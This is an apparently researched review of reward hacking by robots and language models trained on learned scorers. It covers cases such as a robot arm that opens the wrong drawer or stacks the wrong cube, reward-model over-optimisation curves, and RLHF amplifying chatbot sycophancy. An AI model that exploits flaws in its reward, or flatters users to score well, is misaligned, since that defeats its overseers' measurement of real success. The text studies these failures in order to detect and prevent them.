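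In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. CLIP compared each image with descriptions of the agent's goal and of other goals, and converted the results into probabilities. When the probability of the agent's goal passed a threshold, the agent earned a reward of 1 and the episode ended. The agents were not trained on the true reward, but it rose along with CLIP's reward. Increasing CLIP's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made its scores more accurate and the agents more successful.

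Baumli and colleagues write that "within the training budget, we did not observe reward hacking". The first half of that sentence matters because over-optimisation begins only after a certain amount of training, and a run that stops earlier can't reveal it. They also define reward hacking narrowly, as a fall in the true reward while the model's reward keeps rising. They did find a steady gap between the two rewards, which they attribute to CLIP's inaccuracy. An agent that regularly earned reward for goals it hadn't reached would widen this gap without meeting their definition. (Some of the gap may have another cause, since they measured CLIP's reward on training goals and the true reward on goals the agent hadn't trained on.)

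Their formula measures only which goal fits an image best, so more training might also lead an agent to pass the threshold with an image that matches none of the descriptions well. Suppose there are ten goals, and a good image of the right one has a cosine of 0.30 with its description and 0.25 with each of the others. If the formula divides the cosines by 0.01 before comparing them, the right goal gets a probability of 94%. A strange image whose cosine is 0.10 with the right description and 0.05 with each of the others gets the same 94%.

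### Why false positives do more damage than missed successes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that it is worse for a scorer to approve a failure than to miss a success. In their games, the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, and they added a vision-language model's score for following written instructions. The score is therefore not the whole reward, but it is the only guidance from the task until the agent first reaches a goal.

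The scores often made agents worse. In Minigrid, a game about visiting objects in the right order, agents without a score reached 24.9 on the researchers' measure of success, while agents with one of two model-based scores reached 12.4 or 19.4. Agents that instead earned a bonus for seeing new things reached 55.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and collects keys, the model rewarded agents that fell off cliffs.

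To separate the effect of false positives from other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model in Montezuma's Revenge with simulated scorers that read the player's position directly from the game. The correct scorer rewarded the player for reaching each point on a planned route, in order. A second scorer also gave a small reward for coming near each point, even if the player was falling past it. A third rewarded reaching the points in any order. The table shows how often agents reached the exit and how quickly they learned.

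| Simulated scorer | Bonus for novelty | Success rate | Learning speed (higher is faster) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 0% | none succeeded |
| None | Yes | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | No | 100% | 0.287 |
| Correct | Yes | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays near each point | Yes | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays in any order | Yes | 16.7% | 0.051 |

With the last scorer, agents kept walking to the door without its key. Completing the whole route would still have earned the most reward, but they rarely completed it.

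Huang and colleagues treat the second row as a scorer that misses every success. Because the agents in that row always reached the exit, the paper concludes that false positives do more harm than false negatives. But this comparison depends on the novelty bonus. The first row also amounts to a scorer that misses every success, and its agents, which had no bonus, always failed. When a vision-language model is the only reward, missing every success does as much harm as rewarding the wrong thing.

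The asymmetry is more convincing when the scorer misses only some successes. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and the scorer misses 30% of successes and approves 5% of failures. The robot then earns 7 rewards for succeeding and about 50 for failing. Halving the rate of missed successes adds one or two correct rewards, while halving the rate of false positives removes about 25 wrong ones. Once the robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes, the same scorer gives 630 correct rewards and only 5 wrong ones. False positives therefore do the most damage early in training, when they can prevent the robot from reaching that success rate.

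Training also changes how often each mistake occurs. If the scorer misses some successes, succeeding earns less than it should, but it can still earn more than anything else the robot does. If the scorer approves an easy failure, the robot repeats that failure and collects more wrong rewards. Huang and colleagues make a related mathematical argument that treats the score as a forecast of future reward. If the forecast is never too high, they can prove a limit on how much it distorts learning. If it is too high for some states, the agent may be drawn to those states and then to other overrated ones, and they have no comparable limit. This proves that false positives can be worse than missed successes, but not that they always are.

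Their remedy, called BiMI, makes the scorer stricter and less repetitive. Each instruction pays only once, when the score passes a threshold set so that about 90% of known successes pass. The reward is then reduced by how often the scorer has recently approved that instruction:

r = max(a − p, 0),

where a is 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of recent moments at which the scorer approved. If it has been approving 40% of the time, an approval pays only 0.6.

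In Minigrid, BiMI raised the weaker agent's result from 12.4 to 37.5. In Crafter, a survival game, the strict threshold alone raised it from 9.4 to 10.7, but subtracting p as well lowered it to 8.0. Players have to eat and drink repeatedly, so a reward that shrinks with frequency discourages something they need to do. An agent without a model's score reached 16.8 in Crafter, higher than any agent with one, partly because the fixed list of instructions didn't cover events such as zombie attacks.

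### A robot that earned reward without assembling the nut

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report reward hacking with a newer model in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came only from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, which assessed from video whether the task was complete. The model often marked the task as complete when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

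Gumbsch and colleagues repaired the scorer by rewriting its instructions. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation, and cuts each one into clips that end at different moments. A second vision-language model sees some of the scorer's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new description of the task. The program keeps the new description if it improves

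(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

A perfect description scores 1.01, and one that rejects everything scores 1.00. One that accepts every finished clip but also 2% of unfinished ones scores 0.99, which is lower than the score for never giving any reward. The search sometimes gets stuck on a description that rejects everything, so the researchers ran it ten times per task, with 100 proposals each time, and kept the best result.

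On a task where the robot moves a can, the model accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and 100% of finished ones when given the original description. With the new description, it accepted 0% of unfinished clips and 68.8% of finished ones. By the reasoning above, the new description is better, since the robot loses about a third of its correct rewards and all of the wrong ones.

The 0% was measured on the same clips that the search used, so it probably makes the new description look better than it is. The unfinished clips also show an expert partway through a successful attempt. None of them show a robot that has finished in the wrong way, for example by leaving the can just outside its target. A policy in training can produce many such endings, and the search had no examples of them.

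The policies trained with the new descriptions are better evidence. Gumbsch and colleagues found that their true success was up to 40% higher than with the original descriptions on one set of simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward achieved 20% more success than the original description after about 100 episodes, and roughly matched a hand-written success check. The new descriptions thus removed enough false positives for the robots to learn, though on some simulated tasks the results fell short of those with the true reward.

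Some of the new descriptions work because they fit the model's mistakes. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because of how the model processes the stick's appearance next to the gripper. This improves the scores for that camera and scene, but a change of lighting or viewpoint could undo the benefit. Gumbsch and colleagues mention this risk and suggest using demonstrations from several cameras.

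### Requiring more confidence

A designer can also keep the question the same and accept only confident answers. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that learns partly from imagined attempts. A video model predicts the results of the robot's movements, a vision-language model judges whether each imagined attempt succeeds, and the robot's policy learns to imitate the ones that pass. The judge is a smaller version of Qwen3-VL that the researchers trained further on the robot's real attempts.

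When asked for a plain yes or no, the judge approved too many failures. Guo and colleagues labelled 40 attempts by hand, and the judge had approved 8 of the 18 failures and 15 of the 22 successes. If half of all imagined attempts succeed, a filter with these error rates produces a collection in which only about 61% do, so the policy would still imitate many failures. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this threshold substantially reduced false positives.

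Missed successes do little harm in this setting, because the video model can generate more attempts to replace the rejected ones. They are harder to replace for a robot that learns directly from its own rewards.

The check on 40 attempts is too small to show that false positives are rare. Even if a threshold had rejected all 18 failures, the true rate of false positives could still plausibly be as high as 15%. More encouragingly, the robot's average success on five real tasks rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only successful real attempts. This comparison supports using the filtered imagined attempts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 0.8 threshold. Two rounds also gave the policy little chance to adapt to the judge's remaining mistakes.

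### Training a scorer on robot videos

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained new scorers on 45,000 examples from real robots, rather than adjusting an existing model's prompts or thresholds. Most public robot videos show successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures. They paired a video with an instruction the robot hadn't followed, or cut the video before the robot had finished. They also used videos of real failures from the RoboArena collection.

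To compare scorers, they built a benchmark of 2,831 episodes, each rated from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect) and checked by a person. They measured each scorer's average distance from the correct rating. RoboReward 8B, the larger of the two new scorers, came first of 22 models with 0.665. GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for this, was close behind at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model made for reasoning about robots, came 11th with 0.906.

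Lee and colleagues then used two of the scorers to train a real robot arm on two tasks. In a third set of runs, the reward was a person's judgement of success. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Average error on the benchmark | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
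| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The trained scorer was clearly more useful than Gemini on the monkey task, where it led to 10 successes out of 20 instead of 2. The person's reward led to 15, though the difference between 10 and 15 could be chance. These figures don't explain why Gemini's scores worked so badly. The robot may have found behaviour that Gemini overrated, or the scores may have been too noisy to learn from.

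Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller scorer, RoboReward 4B, rose from 0.845 to 1.450, although its error on RoboArena videos hardly changed. Even the best scorer, RoboReward 8B, was off by 1.394 on average for one two-armed robot, more than twice its overall error.

An average error also doesn't distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high. A scorer that gives 4 to every perfect episode and one that gives 5 to every near miss are both off by one point on those episodes. The second is more dangerous as a reward because the robot can get the top score without finishing the task.

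### Accuracy before training and after it

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a scorer's accuracy on recorded episodes correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of policies trained with that scorer. Huang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. In Crafter, 98% of one scorer's approvals were correct on recorded test examples, yet agents trained with it did worse than agents trained without any score.

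The fixed instructions in Crafter explain some of this, but the training methods probably matter too. The Crafter agents learned from scratch and could try anything the game allowed. The RoboReward robots started with a policy already trained on demonstrations, and further training only changed which of that policy's movements they used, so they were less likely to behave very differently from the recorded episodes. A scorer's accuracy on recordings is a better guide to how well it will work as a reward when the policy stays close to the recorded behavior.

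*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and makes a similar distinction. When a scorer selects from a fixed set of recordings, its average accuracy is a reasonable measure, because the recordings weren't produced to score well. A training reward has to meet a much stricter requirement, which the paper describes as "no exploitable region". Training keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores well, so even one rare kind of scoring mistake can make the score useless.

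Researchers test a scorer in three ways: comparing it with human labels on fixed examples, measuring how good a policy it trains, and examining what happens when something searches for its mistakes. RoboReward's benchmark is the first kind of test, and its robot experiments are the second. The nut experiment comes closest to the third, because it tracks both predicted reward and true success while the policy trains.

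The same measurement would be useful after a repair. Researchers could save the policy at several points in training, collect the episodes the scorer approves from each saved policy, and have people or a simulator check what share are real successes. If this share falls over training, the policy is moving towards the scorer's mistakes, even if overall success is still rising. A confidence threshold needs the same repeated check, because an error rate measured on earlier episodes may not hold after the policy changes.

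On present evidence, better scorers mostly change which mistakes an agent can exploit, rather than removing them all. Larger models, better prompts, stricter thresholds and training on failures all removed mistakes that had held agents back, and the resulting policies did more of what people wanted. But none of these experiments shows that the improved scorer is free of exploitable mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be rare enough that training ends before a policy finds them, but this depends on the task, the starting policy and the amount of training as well as on the scorer.

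## Robots that learned to open the wrong drawer

Designers who train a robot on a learned score usually check that the scorer rates successes above failures and that the robot succeeds more often after training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that passed both checks while learning to act on the wrong object. It was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training made it more likely to open that drawer, but also more likely to open the upper one instead.

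### The drawer task

The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer opening if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In most of the other failures, the robot achieves very little. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so Luo and colleagues could measure these outcomes without using the scorer.

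A diffusion policy controls the robot. This network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a short sequence of movements is left. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and tested it before and after on the same 512 random seeds.

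The main scorer was Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, *Robometer*, 2026), which was built from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained on over a million robot and human videos. It estimates how far a task has progressed and whether it is complete, and can compare two videos. Luo and colleagues used its estimated probability of success at the last of eight frames as the whole reward. In other runs, they used ratings from Lee and colleagues' RoboReward-8B, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the control runs, they used the true result, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened.

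Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, found that RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. They had trained Robometer to give no credit when a video was paired with instructions for a different task. On one task, a robot trained with RoboReward reached 55% success, while one trained with Robometer went from 20% to 85%.

### Success and failure rose together

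The table shows changes in percentage points. The figures for Robometer and the true result are averages of five runs each, and the others are averages of three runs each.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer openings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True result | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both outcomes. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs per reward. Across all eight, the rate of wrong-drawer openings was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the true result as the reward. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

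The third row uses the recipe that Liang and colleagues published for training robots. It penalizes the robot for each step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and stops the penalty once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the penalty stopped in 89% of wrong-drawer openings but only 73% of successes. It also tended to stop earlier in wrong-drawer openings, around step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for successes.

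Luo and colleagues then ran policies trained in simulation on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per condition. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before reinforcement learning, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true result. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true result. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer openings between the two kinds of training has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that training on Robometer led to more of these errors on the real robot, but uncertain how many more.

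### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

A common measure of a scorer's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but it was 0.539, barely better than guessing, when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer openings alone.

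The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. Weighting each figure by its share of the failures gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the first term would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

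Luo and colleagues rescored the same attempts under different instructions to test whether the word "middle" affected Robometer's scores at all. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the wrong drawer under the original instruction averaged 0.60, even though the top drawer was now the correct one. Robometer could recognise that the task was to open a drawer, but did not reliably connect the instruction to a particular drawer. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

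### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a formula for training under a KL penalty. Suppose training maximises

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy).

A large β makes departures from the starting policy expensive, so optimisation is weak. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the policy that maximises this quantity. It gives an attempt with reward r the probability

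p(attempt) = p₀(attempt) × e^(r/β) / Z,

where p₀ is the probability under the starting policy and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the quantity being maximised, which becomes

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence from the policy in the formula).

The first term is fixed. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy does better.

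This formula re-weights the probabilities of attempts, not their rewards. It applies to any reward, and if the reward is a product, r is that product.

When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Averaging over all attempts with a given outcome then gives

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (outcome's mean reward − overall mean reward)/β).

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall average. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should become more common. Wrong-drawer openings don't have to score higher than successes to become more common, because the many low-scoring failures keep the average down.

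The table shows this calculation for β = 0.5 with the full exponential, assuming every attempt has the mean score for its outcome. The mean score for other failures follows from the other figures.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | e^(r/β) | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.4% |

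In this example, wrong-drawer openings keep increasing until the overall mean passes 0.61. By then, almost no other failures are left. A designer who stops training earlier sees only that success has improved.

Luo and colleagues compared attempts on the same seeds before and after training, using a second starting policy and another drawer layout, and found the same shift. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had first failed without opening the wrong drawer became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer openings, while 50 wrong-drawer openings became successes.

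The formula is only an approximation for these runs, because their training method limits the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the starting policy. Training can also produce new behaviour, but the formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviour occurs. When Luo and colleagues chose β to match the rise in score, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

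*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The paper also shows that the change depends on how mixed the chatbot's starting behaviour is. If the chatbot almost always corrects the user at first, training has little agreement to amplify.

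### When success falls instead

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. The second starting policy had trained on both scorers at earlier stages. Its wrong-drawer openings averaged 0.70 on Robometer, compared with 0.63 for its successes. The next table applies the formula to these means, again ignoring the spread within each outcome.

| Strength of optimisation | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
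| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| β = 0.5 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| β = 0.1 | 41% | 59% | 1% |
| β = 0.05 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| β = 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer openings both increase by replacing other failures. Once no other failures are left, wrong-drawer openings can increase only by replacing successes. The success rate therefore rises and then falls, which is the familiar pattern of over-optimisation.

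Luo and colleagues saw such a fall in a simpler experiment. They froze the network and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the network to turn into movements. In two runs, they trained the selector with GRPO on Robometer's score. Successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on the true result reached 54 and 58 successes, so the frozen network could do the task.

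With only 24 choices, the formula gives the best selector almost exactly, so these selector experiments also test it more directly. Across 26 sets of results from two tasks, two scorers and two training methods, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In the drawer runs with Robometer, the growth in wrong-drawer openings correlated at 0.80 with the gap between their mean score and the overall mean, but at only 0.10 with the starting AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer openings.

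### Predictions about stacked cubes

Luo and colleagues also made predictions before training, because a rule that explains finished experiments may have been fitted to them. In their second task, a robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies nearby. The starting policy mostly picks a cube by its position, and colour has little effect on its choice. Stacking the decoy therefore tends to replace stacking the target, so the relevant scores to compare are those of these two outcomes.

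Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly red and lay there, wrong-cube stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase. They predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places, or when the target stayed in the first position but training used both decoy colours. (Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube much lower, which tipped the balance towards the target's position.)

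All three predictions held. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to 0% in each of the others, where success reached 88% and 84%. Training on the true result removed wrong-cube stacks in all three arrangements. Swapping two cubes therefore determined whether the same scorer trained a robot that usually succeeded or one that usually stacked the wrong cube.

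With the cubes swapped, wrong-cube stacks averaged about 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. The drawer rule, which uses all attempts as its comparison, would have wrongly predicted an increase. To choose the right comparison, the designer needs to know which behaviours the policy can substitute for one another.

### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a designer can use it to test a reward before spending anything on training:

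1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the mean reward for wrong-object failures with the mean for the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts, or a person can label them from video. In videos of the real robot before training, wrong-drawer openings scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

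The check was right in all nine comparisons Luo and colleagues tried, and they made seven of those predictions before training. This is good evidence for it, but the comparisons come from only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. They also all involve a kind of failure the researchers already knew to look for. Someone has to define the bad outcome in step 2, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to measure. The check would probably have missed the NetHack agent's hallucinated oracle, because an untrained agent would almost never have eaten the corpse and waited beside a monster.

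Measuring how far a policy has moved from its starting point cannot replace checking which drawer the robot opens. The policies trained on Robometer and those trained on the true result ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting policy, 2.46 and 2.33 per decision, but only the Robometer policies had learned to open the wrong drawer. Stopping training earlier limits the increase in wrong-drawer openings but does not prevent it. In the runs from the second starting policy, these openings had increased by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

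### Multiplying Robometer by a verifier

Luo and colleagues also tested a re-weighted reward by multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a verifier, a small classifier that estimated the probability of success from the policy's camera features. They fitted the verifier to 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, including some from policies trained on learned rewards. The table shows percentage-point changes from the second starting policy.

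| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying Robometer's score by the verifier's prevented the increase in wrong-drawer openings and nearly doubled the gain in success. On the starting policy's attempts, the verifier's score averaged 0.05 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.12 for all attempts. Robometer's score can't exceed 1, so the product for wrong-drawer openings averaged at most 0.05, however much Robometer overrated them.

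But the verifier alone did just as well. The last two rows differ by well under the uncertainty, so keeping Robometer in the reward had no measurable benefit. The selector experiments gave the same result. With GRPO on the drawer task, the product led to 56 and 52 successes out of 64, the verifier alone led to 55 and 53, and neither led to any wrong-drawer openings.

The product worked because one factor gave low scores to the mistake that the other scored highly. Multiplying scores from two models that both score the mistake highly would not help. For example, Robometer and RoboReward-8B gave average scores of 0.61 and 0.95 to the first starting policy's wrong-drawer openings. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at least their sum minus 1, so the product of these scores would average at least 0.56 on wrong-drawer openings. Over all attempts, it would average at most 0.32, Robometer's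 own average. The check would therefore still predict more wrong-drawer openings.

The verifier also needed labels of the true result for this particular task. A designer who can get them may not need a general-purpose scorer.

### Putting the other drawers back

Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt in simulation, they went back to the recorded scene at each of the eight frames, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the frame again. The robot and the middle drawer stayed as they were. Robometer then scored the new images, in which the upper drawer never moved.

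This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer openings from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check predicted no increase. In three training runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.9, almost the same as with the true result. On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original score. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

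Luo and colleagues also redrew the pictures without moving anything back, to check whether the redrawing itself was responsible. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks.

A simpler repair, a gate on movement, failed badly on the drawer task. It kept Robometer's score only if no object outside the instruction had moved more than 1 mm, and otherwise set the reward to zero. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than that, so the gate removed the reward for nearly all of them. After training, the robot succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts, down from 88. Wrong-drawer openings also fell, from 72 to 29, but mostly because the robot now achieved very little. The gate removes the whole reward for a harmless nudge, just as it does for opening the wrong drawer, while redrawing the scene removes only the credit for the unwanted movement.

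Redrawing needs a simulator that can restore earlier scenes, so it doesn't work for attempts on a real robot. It also puts unnamed objects back in their earlier positions in the pictures that Robometer scores, which hides damage such as a knocked-over vase. Some tasks require the robot to move objects that the instruction doesn't name, such as the lid of a box it has to empty, and redrawing hides those movements too.

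### Correcting the scorer

Luo and colleagues also recommend training scorers on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object in the same scene. Robometer's mismatched instructions came from other tasks anywhere in its video collection, so most were probably much easier to reject than "open the middle drawer" paired with a video of a robot opening the upper one. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found in *Position* that showing a scorer real robot failures, with a reward label for each moment, improved its accuracy by about 10% even on their hardest tasks.

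General training on robot failures may not be enough. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. They averaged each model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, and the best model, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. The models did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved, which seems to conflict with Robometer's trouble with drawers. Perhaps most of those objects looked different, whereas the drawers in Luo and colleagues' cabinet differ mainly in position.

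*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) splits scoring into two calls. In the first, a vision-language model describes what the robot did. It receives a list of the objects in the scene but not the instruction. The second call compares this description with the instruction and assigns the score. This is meant to stop the model from describing the instructed action when the robot did something else.

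A test of the method used a real robot that was supposed to put a piece of fruit in a bowl but kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead. The new scorer gave no reward for the cone, and success rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes of training. With TOPReward, an earlier scorer that gave high rewards for both objects, success ended at 5%.

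## How far a learned reward model can be optimised

The drawer robot trained on Robometer's score succeeded less often after strong optimisation than it had before training. Designers would like to know in advance how far they can optimise a learned score before this happens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later studies have mostly copied their set-up.

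### A gold model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation requires a rating of true quality at many points in training, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the true reward. The experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was better. The researchers kept 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing.
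2. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves it alone: the model writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. Choosing in this way still moves the output away from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of

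KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

The paper includes one prompt in full, a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water.

| Answers sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
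| 3,000 | a hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 samples the output is the right answer, and with 100 it is nonsense that gets too high a proxy score. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold score to 0. The gold score R then fitted these formulas:

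- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines how much gold reward the policy gains as it moves away, and β determines how quickly further movement reduces that gain. Both depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/2β, where the gold score peaks at α²/4β. The score falls back to 0 at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to 0 at d = 10. Beyond that, the score is lower than it was before any optimisation.

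A distance of 5 is a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion sampled answers per prompt, so nobody would reach the peak by sampling with these coefficients. With β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = e^(α/β − 1),

and its height is β times that distance. The gain disappears at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, and the score returns to 0 at d = 7.4. The coefficients of the two formulas are not interchangeable: β = 0.1 would put the reinforcement-learning peak at a distance of about 8,100.

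The best-of-n formula is unusually well supported. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several others, and they note that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Neither curve could fall if the proxy's errors were only normally distributed noise, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant, in which an optimised policy writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

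### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could move further before its gold score fell. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size. With α held fixed, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 in the formula moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20.

Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Reusing the same data helped less than collecting more. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

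The size of the language model had little effect on over-optimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is some evidence that a more capable policy doesn't exploit a proxy faster, but it comes from only two sizes, both small by current standards.

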